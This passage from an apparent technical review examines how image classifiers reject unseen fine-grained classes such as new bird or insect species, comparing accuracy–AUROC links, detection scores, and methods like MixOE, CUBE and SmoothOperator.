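where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues found that a very high value of 0.9 worked best. With 20 known classes, this formula gives the correct class a target of only 14.5% and every other class 4.5%. A network that matched these targets would give its answers a top probability of about 14.5% while getting 84% of them right, so it would be very badly calibrated. If Vaze and colleagues smoothed the labels in this standard way, the calibration argument can't explain why AUROC rose so much at this step. Label smoothing probably affects the acceptance scores directly, as well as through accuracy.

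### Why accuracy does not close the gap

The SSB's car classifier classifies 97.1% of known cars correctly, but its AUROC on hard unseen cars is 82.2%. The bird classifier is about 11 points less accurate, at 86.2%, yet its AUROC on hard unseen birds is only about 3 points lower.

The formula for splitting AUROC shows that the car classifier could gain little by correcting its remaining errors. The classifier misnames only 2.9% of known cars. Even if all of these now score below every unseen car, and would score like the other known cars once corrected, AUROC on the hard cars would rise only from 82.2% to $82.2 / 0.971$, or about 84.7%. Any larger gain would have to come from better separating unseen cars from the known cars that the classifier already names correctly, which closed-set accuracy doesn't measure.

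A highly accurate classifier can also reject unseen classes very well. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) presents a benchmark that treats each animal as a separate class. One of its two networks identified 99.5% of known animals correctly and had an AUROC of 99.2% against unknown ones. With a threshold strict enough to accept only one in 1,000 images of unknown animals, the system accepted and correctly identified fewer of the known ones, 93.6%. Cars and cattle differ in many ways, but the comparison shows that a classifier with near-perfect accuracy can have an AUROC of 82% or 99%.

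A strong correlation between accuracy and AUROC across classifiers doesn't show that accuracy narrows the gap between easy and hard unseen classes. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%. Their AUROCs are 80%, 82% and 84% on easy classes, and 72%, 74% and 76% on hard ones. Accuracy correlates perfectly with both sets of scores, but the gap stays at 8 points. The gap narrows only if AUROC rises faster with accuracy on the hard classes than on the easy ones.

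The gains can also be small. Li and colleagues tested three ResNets of increasing depth on new classes that differ from ImageNet's in meaning but not in style. Using MSP with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, ResNet-18 wrongly accepted 83% of the new images as known, ResNet-34 accepted 81% and ResNet-50 accepted 77%.

### Training on finer labels

Training on more detailed labels than the task requires can improve both accuracy and rejection. Lang and colleagues' species classifier rejected birds from new genera, families and orders better than the classifiers trained on those coarser labels.

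The species classifier also named genera, families and orders more accurately than the classifiers trained on those labels. Lang and colleagues took the genus, family or order of whichever species it named. Only the species classifier could be tested on new species in known genera, because such a bird isn't new to a classifier that names genera. The finest labels gave the best rejection at every distance where the classifiers could be compared.

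Accuracies are comparable only if they are measured on the same task. The species classifier named the correct species for 67.4% of birds, while the order classifier named the correct order for 75.5%. Despite its higher score, the order classifier was worse than the species classifier at naming orders and at rejecting new ones.

Lang and colleagues attribute the better rejection to better accuracy, as Vaze and colleagues do. Another possible reason is that species labels force the network to learn finer details, as separate breed labels did in Long and colleagues' experiment with dogs. The number of images per class may matter too. It is roughly equal across species but very uneven across larger groups, which could hurt the coarser classifiers. The bird experiment can't separate these explanations, because accuracy and detail increase together.

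Whatever explains the result, it may be worth training a classifier on species labels if they are available, even when users only need the family.

### When accuracy and rejection come apart

Lang and colleagues also found that rejection can improve while accuracy falls. When they penalised features that reveal a bird's genus, family or order, strengthening the penalty at first raised AUROC on new species in known genera but lowered accuracy on known species. Beyond a certain strength, AUROC fell too. The moderate penalty used for their main results hardly changed accuracy, so the trade-off appears mainly at stronger penalties.

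The reverse treatment, training the network to predict genus, family and order as well as species, also raised AUROC, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points for birds and 0.6 for insects. Lang and colleagues consider these losses small enough to treat accuracy as unchanged. Either way, the improvement in rejection can't have come from naming more species correctly.

Similarly, in the SSB results on birds, ARPL and the ordinary classifier have almost the same accuracy (85.9% and 86.2%), but ARPL's AUROC is 4.8 points lower on the easy classes and 3.8 points lower on the hard ones. On ImageNet, ARPL is slightly less accurate but slightly better at rejection.

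Krumpl and colleagues present the largest challenge to the correlation. They trained the same network design on the same images in 56 ways, which removed the differences in size and design that complicate the earlier comparison. They tested each version with 21 detection methods on eight sets of unknown images, ranging from the SSB's hard ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

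Among networks with accuracy up to that of the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), more accurate ones tended to reject unknown images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04. Rejection performance rose and then fell slightly as accuracy increased in every category of unknown images, including the group with the SSB's hard classes.

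A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so it is better evidence that higher accuracy stops helping than that it does harm. Low accuracy may not explain the rising part of the pattern either. Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and that training may have caused their poor rejection.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that further accuracy may not help because some training methods that raise it also make known and unknown images overlap more. These methods blend two training images or paste part of one into another, which compresses the network's features and narrows the range of its highest logits. How much this matters depends on the detector. ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, became much worse at detecting unknown images at high accuracy, while some other detectors were almost unaffected.

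Li and colleagues found a similar change in a more varied group of 54 networks. With MSP, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. From there, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they rejected new classes, and their pretraining data mattered more. The correlation weakened, but more accurate networks still generally did better.

Noisy training labels can almost eliminate the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to reject unseen classes. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared methods for learning from CIFAR-100 with a label-noise rate of 50%. Among methods with similar accuracy, AUROC on near unknowns ranged from 47.8%, slightly worse than chance, to 77.4%. Only about 4% of labels are wrong in the dataset behind the SSB's birds, so the effect there is probably much smaller.

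Bahavan and colleagues provide recent evidence for the link from tests on the SSB itself. Their method applies more label smoothing to images that clearly belong to their class and less to images that resemble another class. Added to four existing training methods, it generally improved accuracy, AUROC and the open-set classification rate (OSCR), with gains of up to 4.7%. But they designed it to make known classes more compact and easier to separate, which could improve classification and rejection independently. The training methods in Krumpl and colleagues' study were designed to improve classification, without regard for unseen classes. That difference may explain why accuracy and rejection rose together in Bahavan and colleagues' study but not in Krumpl and colleagues'.

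## Do the best detection methods stay best when unseen classes are similar?

The best detection methods often don't stay best when unseen classes are similar to the known ones. Some scores that reject nearly all unrelated images reject hardly any images from similar unseen classes, and training on unrelated images seldom helps with similar ones. Several newer methods target similar classes and reject more of these images, but usually by only a few percentage points.

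### How rankings change with distance

In Lang and colleagues' tests on birds and insects, the maximum logit score (MLS) did best on unseen species between one and six hops from the known ones. At seven hops, where the unknowns are plants and fungi, a score based on disagreement within an ensemble did better. This score compares the probabilities $p_m$ from each of $M$ networks, trained from different random starting weights, with the ensemble's average $\bar{p}$:

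$$S_{\text{KLD}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}\big(\bar{p}(\cdot \mid x) \,\big\|\, p_m(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The AUROC for birds one hop away, with ensembles of five networks, was 70.1% with MLS, 67.0% with disagreement and 64.1% with distance to the nearest training image. The order was the same for insects, at 78.0%, 74.6% and 72.6%.

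One possible reason is that networks trained on the same species learn many of the same features. If a new bird shares these features with a known relative, all five networks may classify it as the same wrong species. A plant has few of these features, so each network's answer depends more on its random starting weights.

The reversal is sharper on the aircraft, car, butterfly and bird tests that Zhang and colleagues built. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) reports results on these tests for several more methods. The table compares three scores by TNR95, averaged over three divisions of each dataset.

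| Score | Aircraft, unrelated images | Aircraft, held-out classes | Birds, unrelated images | Birds, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71% | 21% | 69% | 22% |
| Energy | 83% | 20% | 77% | 19% |
| ViM | 100% | 7% | 85% | 9% |

The energy score combines all the logits instead of using only the highest. ViM adds a logit that grows with the part of the feature vector lying outside the main directions in which known images vary. Of the seven methods in the comparison that train without auxiliary images, ViM ranks first for unrelated images and last for held-out classes on aircraft, cars and birds. On held-out aircraft, it rejects barely more than the 5% that random guessing would reject.

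ViM's results make sense if a new bird species mostly combines features that already vary among the known ones. Little of its feature vector would then lie outside the directions in which known species usually vary, while a large part of a car's vector may. The energy score loses less than ViM, but on the car dataset it raises the rejection rate for unrelated images from 87% to 99% and lowers the rate for held-out classes from 56% to 44%.

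Two methods that perform almost equally on distant unknowns can differ widely on similar ones. In insect tests, *CUBE* compares two existing scores, OODD and fDBD, on the same trained classifier. Their AUROCs are 96.5% and 96.2% on species that are not moths, but 82.8% and 92.7% on new species from the same region as the known ones.

Factors other than similarity also change the ranking. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared three established methods, MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, on 16 pairs of known and unknown datasets. ODIN adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image before scoring it. They trained the same type of network throughout and chose all settings without using unknown images.

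No method won on every pair. The Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the known images, Mahalanobis beat MSP on seven pairs and ODIN on three. They attribute the decline to having too few images to estimate well how the features vary together. This may matter for fine-grained tests, where training sets are often small. For example, Zhang and colleagues' bird classifiers learn each species from about 37 images.

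Two artificial examples show why no ranking of detection methods can hold everywhere. In each, a straight line perfectly separates two known classes of points on a plane. In one example, the unknown points lie far from both the known points and the line. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from the line, so MSP gives every unknown point higher confidence than every known point. Its AUROC is therefore 0%, while a distance score reaches 100%.

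In the other example, the unknown points lie close to the line, and a few stray known points lie near them. MSP reaches 100% because the classifier's confidence is low near the line. The distance score reaches only 32.5% because the stray points put the unknowns close to known data. A bird of an unseen species can be close to known birds but not near a boundary between two species, which would make it hard for both kinds of score to detect.

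Tajwar and colleagues' datasets contain everyday objects, house numbers, faces and scenes, so their results don't measure the effect of fine-grained similarity. They do show that even without such similarity, a method's success over others on a few pairs of datasets is weak evidence that it will outperform them on other pairs.

### Mixing known images with outliers

Outlier exposure fine-tunes a trained classifier on images of known classes, which keep their correct labels, and on auxiliary images. For auxiliary images, the target is an equal probability for every known class, which is 0.5% each with 200 bird species.

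This teaches the network to be unsure about images with few of the features that identify known birds, such as cars and aircraft. It doesn't teach the network how to treat images with most but not all of a known bird's features. Those images probably fall in the area around the known clusters that the auxiliary images did not cover in Zhang and colleagues' plots.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), makes training images that fall in this area. For each one, it takes a known image $x_{\text{in}}$ with label $\mathbf{y}$ and an auxiliary image $x_{\text{out}}$, and draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The linear version averages the two images pixel by pixel:

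$$\tilde{x} = \lambda \, x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda) \, x_{\text{out}}$$

The cut version instead pastes a piece of one image into the other, with $\lambda$ setting the share that comes from the known image. Both versions use the same target:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \lambda \, \mathbf{y} + (1-\lambda) \, \mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\mathbf{u}$ gives each of the $K$ known classes a probability of $1/K$. With 200 species and $\lambda = 0.7$, the target is $0.7 + 0.3/200 = 70.15\%$ for the correct species and $0.3/200 = 0.15\%$ for each of the other 199. When $\lambda = 1$, the input is an ordinary labelled bird image, and when $\lambda = 0$, it is an auxiliary image with the uniform target used in outlier exposure.

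The target has the same form as label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1 - \lambda$. MixOE smooths more when less of the known bird remains, whereas ordinary label smoothing uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every image. The network also trains on unmixed known images and uses MSP as its score at test time.

Zhang and colleagues trained their standard classifiers for ten more epochs with MixOE, using at most 70,000 auxiliary images. The table gives the TNR95 for the cut version of MixOE, averaged over the three divisions.

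| Dataset | Unrelated images: MSP | Outlier exposure | MixOE | Held-out classes: MSP | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71% | 99% | 99% | 21% | 20% | 29% |
| Cars | 87% | 100% | 100% | 56% | 52% | 69% |
| Butterflies | 88% | 93% | 94% | 33% | 31% | 40% |
| Birds | 69% | 98% | 92% | 22% | 21% | 27% |

The cut version rejected more held-out images than MSP in all twelve divisions, which is good evidence of an improvement. On birds, the gains in the three divisions were 5.1, 2.3 and 5.4 percentage points. The size of the improvement is less certain because the table doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs on the same division.

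MixOE doesn't narrow the gap between similar and unrelated unknowns on every dataset. On birds, the difference in rejection rates grows from 46 percentage points with MSP to 65 with MixOE, because MixOE improves the rejection of unrelated images far more than that of held-out species. With MixOE, the classifier still labels about 73% of held-out birds as a known species. MixOE also rejects fewer unrelated images than outlier exposure does on this dataset, so the better choice between them depends on which unknowns the system will encounter.

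Some of the gain on held-out classes comes from the mixing rather than from the auxiliary images. When Zhang and colleagues mixed known images only with each other, rejection of held-out classes still improved, though less than with MixOE. Rejection of unrelated images rarely improved. Adding ordinary outlier exposure to this mixing reduced accuracy by as much as 10%, and TNR95 on held-out classes could fall 20% below MSP's. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two objectives gave conflicting targets to images with similar features.

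MixOE also raised closed-set accuracy, from 82.1% to 83.5% on birds. The MixOE paper suggests that mixed images close to the known clusters act as extra training data, which fine-grained datasets often lack. Better accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in rejection. Even if the 1.4% of known birds that the classifier newly gets right went from scoring below every held-out bird to scoring above all of them, AUROC would rise by only 1.4 points, and it rose by 2.5.

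The cut version gained more than the linear one on aircraft, cars and butterflies, and the same on birds. This may be because pasting something over a bird's wing removes a feature completely, so the bird resembles an unseen relative that lacks the wing bar. The linear version averages images, which weakens every feature a little and looks more like a known bird in poor light. One could test this explanation by checking whether the cut version also makes the classifier more likely to reject partly hidden known birds.

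### Auxiliary species instead of web images

Web photographs need mixing because they look very different from the known classes. Images of other species in the same domain, where available, can directly serve as examples near the boundary. *CUBE* uses such images for insects and learns a separate boundary around each known species.

CUBE stands for Class-conditioned Unknown Boundary Evidence. For each known species, it stores several typical feature vectors. Given an image of an auxiliary species, it finds the few known species whose stored vectors are most similar to the image's features, since the classifier is most likely to mistake the auxiliary species for one of these. Training then lowers the total probability that the classifier assigns to those known species.

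Each known species $c$ also has a second output, called an exit logit $e_c$, alongside its usual logit $z_c$. Together they give the probability that an image resembling species $c$ actually belongs to something else:

$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{e^{e_c(x)}}{e^{z_c(x)} + e^{e_c(x)}}$$

Suppose the model gives species A a logit of 9 for an insect from an unseen species, which is high enough for MLS to accept the image. If the exit logit for A is 11, then $\pi_A$ is about 88%, so the system can reject the image despite the high logit. Training pushes $\pi_c$ towards 0 for members of a species and towards 1 for the auxiliary images that resemble it. Training also blends the feature vectors of known and auxiliary images and uses the auxiliary image's share of the blend as the target, much as MixOE does with whole images.

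CUBE uses the auxiliary species again at test time, storing the average feature vector of each. It treats an image as more likely to be an unseen species if the image lies closer to a nearby auxiliary species than to the species the classifier predicted. A separate biological vision-language model, trained to match images with text, then checks whether the prediction is plausible. The final score is the sum of these signals.

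The tests use the Central American part of the Open-Insect benchmark, with a ConvNeXt-T network and five training runs. The table shows AUROC for the three groups of unknown species, with standard deviations across runs where *CUBE* reports them.

| Method | New species, same region | New species, elsewhere | Not moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| MixOE | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 98.1% ± 0.3 | 98.1% ± 1.1 |
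| Extended, the strongest earlier method overall | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 98.3% ± 0.3 | 98.3% ± 0.4 |
| CUBE | 95.8% ± 0.4 | 98.7% ± 0.1 | 99.1% ± 0.2 |

On species from the same region, CUBE improves on the strongest earlier methods by 0.8 points. The gain is about twice the standard deviation and is statistically significant in a test that pairs the runs by random seed. On images from Barro Colorado Island, a separate source, CUBE wrongly accepts 16.1% of unknown insects at the usual threshold, compared with 17.9% for MixOE and 22.8% for Extended.

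Adding the components one by one suggests that the first matters most for same-region species. It only lowers the probability of the nearest known species on auxiliary images, yet it raises AUROC from 92.9% to 94.9%. The exit logits and blended features bring AUROC to 95.6%, and the remaining components add 0.2 points in total. The vision-language model's score helps with insects that are not moths, but it lowers AUROC on same-region species from 95.9% to 95.8%.

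A variant called CUBE-E also uses the place where each photograph was taken, but this helps least with the species that are hardest to reject. It raises AUROC from 98.7% to 99.7% on species from elsewhere, presumably because those insects were often photographed outside the known species' range. On species from the same region, it adds only 0.2 points. On Barro Colorado Island, it increases false acceptances from 16.1% to 19.5%.

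### Removing features that related classes share

Lang and colleagues' hierarchy-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal a bird's genus, family or order, works without auxiliary images.

The method adds classifiers for genus, family and order to the usual one for species, all using the same feature vector. In ordinary training, each classifier's error signal, or gradient, passes back into the network and changes the features to reduce that error. Lang and colleagues reverse the sign of this signal for the coarser classifiers before it reaches the network. The genus classifier still learns to predict the genus from the features, but the network changes the features to make that harder.

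Let $L_0$ be the loss for species and $L_1, \dots, L_T$ the losses for the coarser groups. Training looks for features $\Phi$ and classifiers $h_0, \dots, h_T$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\, h_0} \; \max_{h_1, \dots, h_T} \; \Big( L_0 - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \Big)$$

In the main experiments, the weight $\gamma$ rises from zero to 0.25 by the end of training, which lets the network learn useful features before the penalty reaches full strength.

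For birds one hop away, AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.9%, a large gain compared with the standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points over five training runs. The opposite treatment reached 69.3% ± 0.5, and the 0.6-point difference between the two treatments is not large compared with that variation. Ensembles of five networks gained slightly more on birds, from 70.1% to 72.7%, and rose from 78.0% to 79.5% on insects.

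The treatment's benefit depends on the score used and on how far the unseen classes are from the training classes. When Lang and colleagues scored images by distance to the nearest training image, the treatment raised one-hop AUROC from 64.1% to 67.8% for birds and from 72.6% to 76.4% for insects. When they scored images by ensemble disagreement, it lowered AUROC from 67.0% to 66.1% for birds and from 74.6% to 72.0% for insects. With MLS, it consistently worsened the rejection of more distant classes.

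The familiarity hypothesis may explain the loss at greater distances. A plant normally scores low for a bird classifier because it lacks features that many birds share. If training has suppressed those features, their absence separates the plant's score less from a bird's. A user who expects both new birds and unrelated images would have to weigh errors on one against errors on the other.

The method also needs a taxonomy for the known classes, and its weight is hard to set without examples of unseen classes. Lang and colleagues suggest choosing a small weight that does not reduce closed-set accuracy.

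### Separating objects from style and background

Li, Huang and Guan also try to remove misleading features, but they target features related to style and background. Their network, DFDNet, adds two kinds of module to a ResNet classifier.

One kind adjusts features inside the network. It blends batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from a group of images and preserves differences between those images, with instance normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics and removes much of its overall style. A Fourier transform then splits the result into amplitude, which mostly carries style, and phase, which mostly carries shape and layout. The module scales the amplitude up or down by an amount the network learns.

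The other module reconstructs the input image from the features. It first uses the classifier to find the region that contributed most to the predicted class. Training rewards accurate reconstruction inside this region and poor reconstruction outside it, so the features keep less information about the background.

Li, Huang and Guan tested DFDNet on Zhang and colleagues' four datasets, alone and with the cut version of MixOE. The figures are TNR95 on held-out classes, averaged over three divisions.

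| Dataset | MSP | DFDNet with MSP | MixOE | DFDNet with MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4% | 24.7% | 29.4% | 30.6% |
| Cars | 56.1% | 54.2% | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Butterflies | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Birds | 22.4% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 30.8% |

Without auxiliary images, DFDNet improves detection on aircraft and birds but slightly worsens it on cars and butterflies. Adding it to MixOE improves TNR95 on all four datasets but lowers AUROC by 0.7 points on aircraft and 0.5 on butterflies. Li, Huang and Guan don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so chance could explain the TNR95 gains on three of the datasets, which are under 1.5 points. The 4.1-point gain on birds is more promising.

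Adding DFDNet's components step by step on birds again affected unrelated images and similar unseen classes differently. A simple combination of the two kinds of normalisation raised TNR95 from 68.7% to 73.3% on unrelated images and from 22.4% to 25.5% on held-out birds. The learned blend, the Fourier step and the reconstruction module together raised TNR95 on unrelated images to 81.4%, but left it at 25.3% on held-out birds. Most of DFDNet therefore seems to help with unrelated images, although it was designed to detect similar classes.

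This fits the method's design. Suppressing background can help the network reject a photograph that shares only its background with the known birds. But a new species differs from its relatives in the bird itself. Li, Huang and Guan count colour and texture as style, though these may be what tells two species apart. The network can learn to keep some of this information, but its training images favour keeping only the colours that separate known species.

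### Adjusting label smoothing image by image

Bahavan and colleagues' SmoothOperator changes the training targets instead of the network. It works with methods that rescale every feature vector to the same length during training, so that only its direction matters. The losses in these methods combine an alignment term, which pulls images of a class together, with a uniformity term, which spreads images apart in all directions. Bahavan and colleagues prove that the labels affect only the alignment term in the four methods they study. More label smoothing therefore weakens the pull towards an image's own class without changing the uniformity term.

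Standard smoothing weakens this pull equally for every image. SmoothOperator reduces the smoothing for images that resemble another known class, which strengthens the pull where classes might overlap. It measures the resemblance with a small classifier that trains alongside the network. If $p_c$ is the probability this classifier gives the correct class and $\hat{p}$ the highest probability among the others, the margin is $u = \hat{p} - p_c$. The smoothing for image $i$ is then

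$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 + e^{|\alpha| u_i}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the usual amount of smoothing and $\alpha$ controls how much it varies. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 4$, an image that clearly belongs to its class, with a margin of −0.9, receives smoothing of about 0.58. One that the classifier finds equally typical of two classes has a margin of 0 and keeps the usual 0.3. A misclassified image with a margin of 0.2 receives about 0.19.

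Bahavan and colleagues trained each of the four methods three times with SmoothOperator and three times without it for their tests on the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). The largest gain was 4.7% in relative terms, with one method's area under the OSCR curve on hard aircraft rising from 64.5% to 67.5%. Averaged over the four methods, the three datasets and four scores, the gain in OSCR was 0.6 points on the easy classes and 0.5 on the hard ones. Many individual gains are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and some are negative.

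The control experiments also cast doubt on the explanation for the hard classes. One gave every image in a batch the batch's average smoothing, so that images resembling another class were treated like the rest. On the hard classes, this was only 0.05 points worse on average than the full method. Nearly all of the method's average gain on those classes could therefore come from the way smoothing increases as the network grows more confident. For one method on birds, smoothing rose from 0.3 to about 0.52 during training. Reversing the assignment, so that the clearest images got the least smoothing, lowered performance by 0.34 points, which suggests that the assignment has some effect.

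SmoothOperator improves detection mostly through the length of the feature vectors, which can still vary once training ends. When length alone was used to separate known from unseen images, SmoothOperator raised AUROC by 2.9 points on the easy classes and 1.6 on the hard ones. Other signals based on length also help more with the less similar classes. The feature vectors of unseen images moved very slightly closer in direction to those of known images.

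The choice of $\alpha$ may also favour less similar classes. Bahavan and colleagues chose it using images from a different fine-grained dataset in place of unseen classes, such as cars for the bird classifier. This avoids using the test classes, but the best setting for rejecting cars may not be the best for rejecting unseen bird species.

### Scores on the Semantic Shift Benchmark in 2026

SpHOR, an earlier method from the same group, is the strongest of the four training methods overall. It assigns each class a direction, pulls the class's images towards that direction, and also trains on mixtures of known images. The table gives AUROC on the easy and hard SSB classes. The first three rows are from Bahavan and colleagues and use MSP. The last row is from Vaze and colleagues in 2021, who used an ordinary classifier with MLS.

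| Method | Birds, easy / hard | Aircraft, easy / hard | Cars, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 2026 | 73.2% / 68.4% | 76.9% / 75.1% | 87.5% / 79.5% |
| SpHOR | 80.8% / 72.2% | 84.4% / 78.0% | 90.3% / 81.4% |
| SpHOR with SmoothOperator | 81.8% / 72.6% | 84.6% / 77.9% | 90.9% / 81.6% |
| Ordinary classifier, 2021 | 88.3% / 79.3% | 90.7% / 82.3% | 94.0% / 82.2% |

Among the 2026 results, the better methods have a larger gap between easy and hard classes. On birds, the gap is 4.8 points for the ordinary classifier, 8.5 for SpHOR and 9.2 with SmoothOperator. The three gaps are 1.8, 6.4 and 6.7 points on aircraft, and 8.0, 8.9 and 9.3 on cars. SpHOR raises scores on hard classes, but it raises them more on easy ones. SmoothOperator adds 1.1 points on easy birds and 0.4 on hard ones, where the standard deviation is also about 0.4.

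The area under the OSCR curve, which also counts images of known classes given the wrong label as errors, follows a similar pattern. For SpHOR with SmoothOperator, it falls from 68.3% with easy unseen classes to 62.2% with hard ones on birds, from 77.6% to 72.0% on aircraft, and from 87.1% to 79.1% on cars.

The best score for SpHOR with SmoothOperator also depends on how similar the unseen classes are to the known ones. PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector and then rescales the result. It beats MSP on easy aircraft (86.7% to 84.6%) but does worse on hard aircraft (75.9% to 77.9%). Across the three datasets, MSP is the best of the four scores on every hard group and on none of the easy ones, although it trails by less than 0.1 points on easy cars.

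The ordinary classifier from 2021 outscores every 2026 entry in the table, but the two studies trained their networks differently, so the gap doesn't show that the newer methods made detection worse. Both studies started from networks trained on photographs of places, but Vaze and colleagues used one trained without labels, while Bahavan and colleagues used one trained with them. The best 2026 bird classifier in the table names 77.3% of known birds correctly, compared with 86.2% in 2021. Bahavan and colleagues also don't specify whether their hard groups include the medium classes, as the 2021 figures do.

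On hard birds, the two ordinary classifiers differ by about 11 points, while SpHOR and SmoothOperator together add about 4. So the choice of starting network and training settings can matter more than the method being tested. It is unclear whether SpHOR or SmoothOperator would still help a classifier as strong as the one from 2021.

### Comparing the gains

The same caution applies to the other methods. The table shows the change in AUROC on the most similar unknowns in each study, using results for birds where the study includes them.

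| Method | Starting network | Extra training information | AUROC before and after | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy-adversarial training | ResNet-50, from scratch | Genus, family and order labels | 68.0% → 69.9% | ± 0.5, five runs |
| MixOE | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | Up to 70,000 web images | 77.1% → 79.6% | Three divisions |
| DFDNet, added to MixOE | ResNet with extra modules | Web images | 79.6% → 81.4% | Average of three divisions only |
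| SmoothOperator, added to SpHOR | ResNet-50, pretrained on places with labels | None | 72.2% → 72.6% | ± 0.4, three runs |
| CUBE | ConvNeXt-T | Images of auxiliary insect species, vision-language model | 92.9% → 95.8% | ± 0.4, five runs |

The final scores can't be ranked, because the tests differ in their species and in how similar the unknowns are. The gains are also hard to compare, because a 2-point increase closes a larger share of the gap to a perfect score at 93% than at 68%. CUBE closes about 41% of the gap to a perfect AUROC, MixOE about 11% on birds, and hierarchy-adversarial training about 6%. MixOE's result is harder still to interpret because its network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains birds, so it may already have features that help with the held-out species.

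CUBE's larger share is due in large part to its auxiliary data. Given access to the same auxiliary species, MixOE removed about 30% of the shortfall on the insect benchmark, while the same basic method removed 11% on birds with web images. The networks, species and starting scores also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. A direct test would be to train MixOE twice on the same known birds, once with web images and once with photographs of other bird species, and compare how well each version rejects species that neither has seen.

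## Is a class still unseen to a model pretrained on web images?

The class may not be unseen, because researchers usually build a fine-grained classifier from a network already trained on other images, and those images may include the classes the classifier is supposed to reject. If they do, a test still measures whether the classifier rejects classes missing from its labelled training set, but not how it responds to a class absent from all its training images.

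Earlier exposure can matter because it changes which features a network has. If a network had been pretrained on the pink-legged bird from the earlier example, under that species' own label, learning leg colour would have helped it classify the bird. The network might keep that feature when researchers retrain it on dark-legged species, or lose it through weight decay.

### Keeping the unseen classes out of pretraining

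Researchers tried to prevent this overlap in earlier benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues pretrained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet for the birds, cars and aircraft of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). Lang and colleagues used no pretraining for iNat2021-OSR.

For the SSB's ImageNet test, Vaze and colleagues used networks that other researchers had already trained. Most had been trained only on the 1,000 known classes, but a vision transformer and a network called MLP-Mixer had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the SSB's unseen classes come. The transformer was the exception to the link between accuracy and rejection on both the easy and the hard classes.

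The overlap is a plausible explanation, but this comparison can't confirm it. MLP-Mixer had the same pretraining, yet Vaze and colleagues single out the transformer. One could test the explanation by pretraining two copies of the transformer, one of them on data without the unseen classes, and comparing how well they reject those classes.

### Comparing an image with a list of names

Removing the test classes is much harder for a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. CLIP is the most widely used model for this purpose. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, according to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). A collection that large probably includes captioned photographs of most bird species in standard datasets.

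CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own text and lowers it between an image and the other texts in the batch. To classify birds, a user inserts each species name into a phrase such as "a photo of a [name]" and compares the image with every phrase. If $\mathbf{f}_x$ is the image's vector and $\mathbf{t}_k$ the vector for the name of class $k$, the probability of that class is

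$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{f}_x, \mathbf{t}_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\cos(\mathbf{f}_x, \mathbf{t}_j)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. Maximum concept matching (MCM), a standard way to detect unknowns with CLIP, uses the highest of these probabilities as the acceptance score. It is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with species names in place of learned class weights.

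With CLIP, the set of known classes $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of names that a user can change without training anything. A class therefore counts as "unseen" if its name is not on the list, even if CLIP was trained on many photographs of it.

Suppose the list contains the indigo bunting, the northern cardinal and the mallard, but not the blue grosbeak, which is a blue songbird like the indigo bunting. The table gives invented similarities for four images, with a temperature of 0.02.

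| Image | Indigo bunting | Cardinal | Mallard | Blue grosbeak (not listed) | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 98.8% |
| Indigo bunting in poor light | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 94.3% |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 96.7% |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 51% |

MCM easily rejects the car. But it scores the grosbeak higher than the poorly lit bunting, so any threshold that accepts this bunting also accepts the grosbeak. CLIP has the information to tell the two species apart, because the grosbeak's image is closest to the grosbeak's name. MCM doesn't use that similarity because the name isn't on the list.

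One remedy is to add names that the system should reject and to score each image by the share of probability that goes to the known names. With "blue grosbeak" added, that share is 73% for the clear bunting, 74% for the poorly lit one and 39% for the grosbeak, so a threshold can now separate the buntings from the grosbeak. But the car has the highest share, 76%, because it matches all four bird names about equally. The added names therefore have to cover unrelated objects as well as similar species.

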